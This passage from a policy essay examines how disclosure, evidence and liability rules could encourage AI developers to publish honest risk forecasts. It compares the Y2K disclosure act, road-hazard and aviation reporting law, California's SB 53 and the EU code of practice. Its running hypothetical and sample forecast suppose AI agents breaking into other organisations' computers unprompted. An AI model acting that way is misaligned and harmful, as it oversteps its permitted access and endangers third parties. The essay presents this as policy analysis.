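In the late 1990s, many computers stored years as two digits and were liable to read 2000 as 1900. Companies needed to know whether their suppliers' systems would keep working. But according to *Investigating The Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, businesses hesitated from the beginning to share what they knew because they feared lawsuits if it proved inaccurate. Congress responded in October 1998 with the *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act*.

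The Act covered almost any communication about whether a system would handle the date change, including projections, timetables and test results. Anyone suing over a false or misleading statement of this kind had to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the statement was material and that the company knew it was false, meant to mislead or was reckless about its accuracy.

A company got more protection if it put the statement in writing and labelled it a "year 2000 readiness disclosure". Nobody suing the company could then use the document to prove that its contents were true. For example, if a software supplier disclosed in this way that its payroll program would probably fail in January 2000, a customer suing it needed other evidence that the program was defective.

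Congress made several exceptions:

- Government agencies could still use the disclosures when enforcing the law.
- A customer could cite a disclosure as a sign that a supplier was going to break its contract.
- A judge could lift the evidence bar if a company had used a disclosure fraudulently or in bad faith.
- Shareholders could still sue over statements in documents that a company filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).
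- Consumers could still sue over what a seller had told them in an advertisement.

The protection was also temporary, and did not cover anything a company said after 14 July 2001.

A similar law for AI would protect developers mainly from people trying to prevent a disaster, and hardly at all from its victims. The 1998 Act bars using a disclosure to prove that its contents are true, but not to prove that the company knew about a danger. The family in the hospital case needs the forecast only for the second purpose, because the break-in itself shows that agents can break into computers. The nonprofits that want to freeze AI development would lose much more, because their case depends on the developers' warnings being true.

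The Act also relaxed antitrust law for companies that worked together on the problem. Developers accused of illegally agreeing to slow down might want a similar exemption. But Congress excluded agreements to fix prices or output from the Act's exemption, and a court could well treat a joint slowdown as a limit on output.

### Did companies disclose more?

The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which coordinated the government's work, thought the Act had led to more disclosure. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), by Congress's own auditors, repeats the council's examples: several large telecommunications companies offered to share information with smaller ones, and electricity industry leaders held regional conferences where they discussed faulty chips and how to test for them. But the council was not a neutral judge, since Congress passed the law "at our urging", according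 to an official statement carried by International Information Programs, a US government information service.

Other evidence is less encouraging. Four months after the Act became law, the Senate Special Committee reported that companies still most often blamed fear of litigation and loss of competitive advantage for their "bare-bones disclosure". IR Impact's *Countdown continues* (1999) found that disclosure had improved by the start of 1999 in both the United States and Europe, even though European governments had shown little interest in changing their liability rules. American companies were also under pressure from the SEC. The Senate Special Committee notes that the SEC issued an enforceable statement of their disclosure duties on 4 August 1998. This was 11 weeks before the Act, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

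Much of what companies disclosed was also uninformative. A bank analyst told IR Impact that most of it was "fairly boilerplate", and a researcher said companies were leaving out the cost of contingency plans and lawsuits. One British insurer had used basically the same two-page statement for about a year. By the time the Senate committee published *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), nearly every business with a website had linked to a readiness statement. But the committee wrote that companies had no incentive to report problems publicly, so the full extent of the failures might never be known.

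The Act probably helped engineers exchange fixes, which benefited everyone involved. There is little sign that it led companies to admit they weren't ready. A developer's forecast that its own agent may attack somebody is much closer to such an admission than to an exchange of fixes.

### Later repairs and dangerous roads

If the developer adds a safeguard after the hospital attack, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars the family from using it to prove that the old safeguards were negligent. One reason is that a company may make a repair because it learned from an accident, not because it was negligent. The more important reason is that companies might put off repairs if juries could treat them as confessions. The family could still mention the new safeguard for another purpose, such as rebutting a claim by the developer that no such safeguard was feasible.

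The rule doesn't cover the 20% estimate, because it applies only to measures that a company takes after the harm. Lawmakers could extend the same reasoning to forecasts, since they want companies to issue warnings as well as make repairs. But excluding a forecast would deprive the jury of much more evidence, because a forecast shows what the company knew before the accident, while a later repair reveals little about that. Texas, by contrast, admits a related kind of warning. Under Rule 407 of the Texas Rules of Evidence, a manufacturer's written notice to a buyer that a product is defective is admissible to prove the defect.

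A federal law on dangerous roads does protect warnings that officials write before an accident. To get federal money for road repairs, states had to survey their roads and list the most hazardous places. According to the National Academies Press, the states refused to comply because they believed the information would expose them to liability. In 1987 Congress barred the lists from evidence in lawsuits over accidents at the places listed, and in 1991 it barred plaintiffs from obtaining them in discovery. Unlike the 1998 Act, this law excludes the documents for every purpose, so an injured driver can't use them to show that officials knew about the danger.

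The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003). Clementina Guillen-Alejandre had died at an intersection that her county had twice asked for federal money to repair. The federal government rejected the first request and approved the second three weeks after her death. The county refused to give her family's lawyer records of earlier accidents there. The Court read the law narrowly, as protecting records that the county's engineers had gathered for their application but not accident reports that the sheriff held for police work. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that Congress hadn't meant to leave plaintiffs worse off than they would have been without the repair programme.

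That principle partly answers the objection that protection deprives injured people of evidence they need. In the hospital case, the family couldn't mention the 20% estimate, but it could still obtain test results and emails that the developer's staff wrote in the ordinary course of their work. As in the chatbot suits, those records would probably be better evidence than the estimate. But the company's lawyers might tell staff to put all their safety work into the protected document, and a court would then have to decide which records existed for some other reason.

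It is harder to answer the objection that protecting forecasts also protects a company that warns of a harm and then does nothing about it. Pierce County needed someone else's money to fix its intersection, whereas a developer that expects its agent to attack other organisations can choose not to release it. A full bar on using forecasts as evidence would close most of the $20 million gap, but it would do so equally for a developer that had spent a year on safeguards and one that had published its estimate and changed nothing.

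### Limiting what the company pays

In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) propose capping the liability of frontier developers whose safety practices are certified by a federal body. Their model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps what the American nuclear industry owes after an accident. They argue that thorough safety records would lower responsible developers' legal costs and give outsiders something to check. They also cite research that found the governance of Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

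Kierans and colleagues are concerned with records of safety decisions rather than predictions, but lawmakers could make an honest forecast one of the conditions for the cap. This condition is essential because hiding a forecast could otherwise still be cheaper than publishing it. If a cap halved every developer's liability, candid or not, publishing the loss-of-control memo would add $15 million and hiding it would add $5 million. A cap also leaves victims of the worst accidents without full compensation.

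A narrower limit would fit the hospital case better. The family would receive full compensation if it proved negligence, but it couldn't use a published forecast to obtain punitive damages if the developer had responded to the forecast with reasonable precautions. A developer that had warned and then done nothing would get no protection. A court would have to decide whether the precautions were reasonable, and a company might try to qualify with minimal ones, but judges and juries already make this kind of assessment in negligence cases.

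Lawmakers made a similar distinction in 1999, when they passed a second law about the year 2000 problem. It limited punitive damages in some lawsuits over computer failures but did not apply to claims for injury or death.

### Reports that only officials see

Aviation regulators collect candid reports by promising confidentiality and, in some cases, waiving penalties. *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), a guidance document from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes one such program. A pilot who makes a mistake sends a report to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA returns the strip of the form that identifies the pilot without keeping a copy, and removes other identifying details from the report. The FAA promises not to use the report for enforcement.

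If the FAA learns of the mistake in some other way, it may still find that the pilot broke the rules. But it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if the violation was unintentional, the pilot had no other violation in the previous five years, and the report went to NASA within ten days. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The programme has collected more than 1.5 million reports since 1976, according to Boldmethod, a website for pilots.

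Because it excludes accidents, this protection would do little for the developer in the hospital case, where somebody has died. Removing names would also work badly for AI, because so few companies train frontier models that a reader could often guess which one had filed a forecast. A pilot is harder to identify because thousands of others might have made the same mistake.

A closer parallel is a separate aviation programme in which airline employees report problems to their employer and the FAA. In 2006 a Comair jet crashed in Lexington, Kentucky, killing 49 people. AIN (2008) reported that the families' lawyers wanted Comair's reports, hoping to show that lax safety practices had contributed to the crash. Comair argued that the programme would "wither and die" if courts released the reports. The judge made Comair hand them over under a confidentiality order. According to Holland & Knight's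 *Court Holds Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Materials Not Protected by Privilege* (2008), the court held that the law barred disclosure to the general public but not to people suing the airline. The court also said Comair should take its argument to Congress or the FAA.

The Flight Safety Foundation noted at the time that American Airlines and its pilots' union were considering abandoning their own 14-year-old programme, though it didn't say the ruling was the reason. Comair's prediction was too gloomy, since US airlines still run such programmes. In 2012 Congress exempted the programmes' reports from public-records requests but didn't bar their use in lawsuits.

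California's SB 53 leaves AI developers in much the same position as Comair. The summaries of catastrophic risk that large developers send to the state's Office of Emergency Services are exempt from California's public-records law, and the office must limit access to staff who need them. But a court can still order a developer to hand over its own copy. The 1998 Act gave companies more protection. When a federal agency made a special request for information about the year 2000 problem, nobody could use a company's answer in any civil lawsuit, although a plaintiff could still use the same facts if they came from another source.

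If the developer in the hospital case had filed its 20% estimate under SB 53 instead of publishing it, the family could still have obtained it in discovery. The number would have appeared later in the case and attracted less attention, so filing would have harmed the developer less than publishing. But the hospital's security staff, who could have acted on the warning, would not have seen it.

This is the main objection to confidential filing, and aviation safety reporting partly answers it. NASA removes identifying details from urgent reports, sends the reports to people who can act, and publishes its general findings. California could similarly warn hospitals about a danger without naming the developer who predicted it. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised annual report on AI safety incidents, but that report doesn't have to cover the companies' risk summaries.

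A confidential forecast may also be dishonest, since outsiders can't check it. During Y2K preparations, the government checked for this by auditing some of the companies that had answered its surveys. International Information Programs reported that audits in the electricity industry found no major discrepancies. California has no equivalent auditors for AI companies' summaries.

### Requiring developers to forecast

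Ramakrishnan doubts that new liability rules alone can make developers candid, so he concludes that government institutions or neutral outside experts need the power to check that developers are properly investigating and reducing risks.

The EU has come closest to requiring forecasts. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio drew up in 2025, asks developers to sort dangerous capabilities into levels. They must estimate when they reasonably expect to have a model above the highest level they have reached. The estimate, which goes to the European Commission's AI Office, can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and developers have to explain the assumptions behind it. They must also describe the safeguards each level requires, so the estimate shows how long they have to prepare those safeguards.

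Signing the code is voluntary, though it is a convenient way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, and Meta refused.

American proposals have mostly concerned what companies are doing now. In October 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed in *Time* that developers tell the public when they first observe a major new capability in a model they are still building. They disagreed about how much regulation AI needs, but both thought the public should know what capabilities to expect. In 2025 Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models, proposed that developers tell selected outsiders, including governments, how they use AI internally. They worried that companies could secretly use their best models to build better ones, a concern Kierans and colleagues repeat.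 Neither proposal would require a developer to say when it expected to have AI that could do all its research, though a government could easily add that question.

The usual objection to compulsory forecasts is that they turn into boilerplate, as companies' statements about the year 2000 computer problem did. A regulator can prevent some of this by asking for a number and a date instead of a discussion. It would have more trouble stopping a company from reporting 5% when its staff believe 20%, because a single event can't show which number was right. A large set of forecasts can provide evidence. If a developer gave 50 independent events a 5% chance each, and those estimates were honest and accurate, the chance of ten or more happening would be less than one in a thousand. Researchers would need several years to collect enough forecasts for such a test, and it couldn't cover catastrophes,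 which are too rare.

The penalty for concealment also has to be large enough to deter it. The $1 million maximum in California and New York for a first violation would offset little of a $20 million gap, even if the company were certain to be caught. Under the EU's AI Act, the maximum for this kind of violation is 3% of worldwide annual revenue. At Anthropic's revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, that would be about $2 billion, so even a 2% chance of the full fine would outweigh the $20 million.

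The possibility of being compelled to disclose may also encourage organizations to do so voluntarily. In 1999 GAO suggested that the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion consider asking for mandatory disclosure if voluntary surveys fell short. The council's later reports filled many of the gaps, including those on railways and health care.

### The hospital case under each rule

| Rule | Can the family use the 20% estimate? | Does the developer still gain by understating the risk? |
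|---|---|---|
| Evidence bar modelled on the 1998 Act | Yes, to show what the developer knew | Almost as much as now |
| Evidence bar modelled on the road law | No | Much less, even if it ignores its own warning |
| No punitive damages based on the forecast if the developer acted on it | Yes, to prove negligence | Less, if it takes real precautions |
| Confidential filing under SB 53 | Yes, once it obtains a copy in discovery | Somewhat less in the filing, but the public hears nothing |
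| Required disclosure | Yes | Less, if the penalty is large and someone checks the number |

The limit on punitive damages works best in this case because it is the only rule that treats a developer that acted on its own warning differently from one that didn't. However, it wouldn't make a reluctant company publish anything. Lawmakers could combine it with required disclosure. Developers would then have to give their estimates and would have less to fear from giving honest ones.

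A 20% estimate is also an unusually easy case for these rules, because it is precise and the predicted harm occurred within a year. None of them would work as well for Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", because a court couldn't tell whether a particular accident was the harm he had predicted, or which precautions would have counted as a response.

### What a developer can do now

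Developers don't have to wait for new laws to make their forecasts safer to publish. Here is the kind of warning that companies often give:

> As AI agents become more capable, they could pose serious cybersecurity risks. We take these risks seriously and are working to address them.

A hospital can't plan around this, and a plaintiff can apply it to almost any attack. The second sentence is also risky because it could become a half-truth if the company's staff are asking for safeguards that executives have refused to pay for.

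A better version would describe the event, give a date and a probability, and explain the grounds for the estimate. It would also make clear which parts are opinion and what the company has done in response. With invented figures, it might read:

> In our opinion, there is a 20% chance that during 2027 at least one of our agents will enter another organisation's computers without permission and without a user asking it to. Our security team made this estimate on 4 December 2026, and we use the same figure in our own planning. In 400 supervised tests, agents attempted this three times, and our monitoring stopped them each time. We expect customers to use the agents in more varied ways than we tested, so the true risk could be considerably higher or lower. Our estimate was 35% before we removed the agents' access to stored passwords and delayed their release by three weeks to improve monitoring.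 We will review the estimate every three months.

The number of tests and the two safeguards have to be accurate because they are facts. The 20% is an opinion, which the company can defend by showing that its staff believed it and had reasonable grounds. The words "in our opinion" wouldn't help if an internal memo put the risk at 50%. The company should keep that day's memo, the test results and a record of who approved the safeguards, because a jury deciding whether it consciously disregarded the danger will want to know what it did after making the estimate.

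In the hospital case, the family would certainly quote the 20%, but the developer could insist that the jury hear the rest of the passage, including the safeguards and the fall from 35%. The family would then ask why the company released an agent with a one-in-five chance of breaking into someone's computers. The company can't answer that question by rewording the forecast. If it has no good answer, it should keep the forecast and delay the release.

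The company also has to keep the forecast up to date. If its security team raises the estimate to 40% in March and the website still lists 20% in June, the plaintiff will have the kind of contradictory documents that outsiders have so far failed to find.
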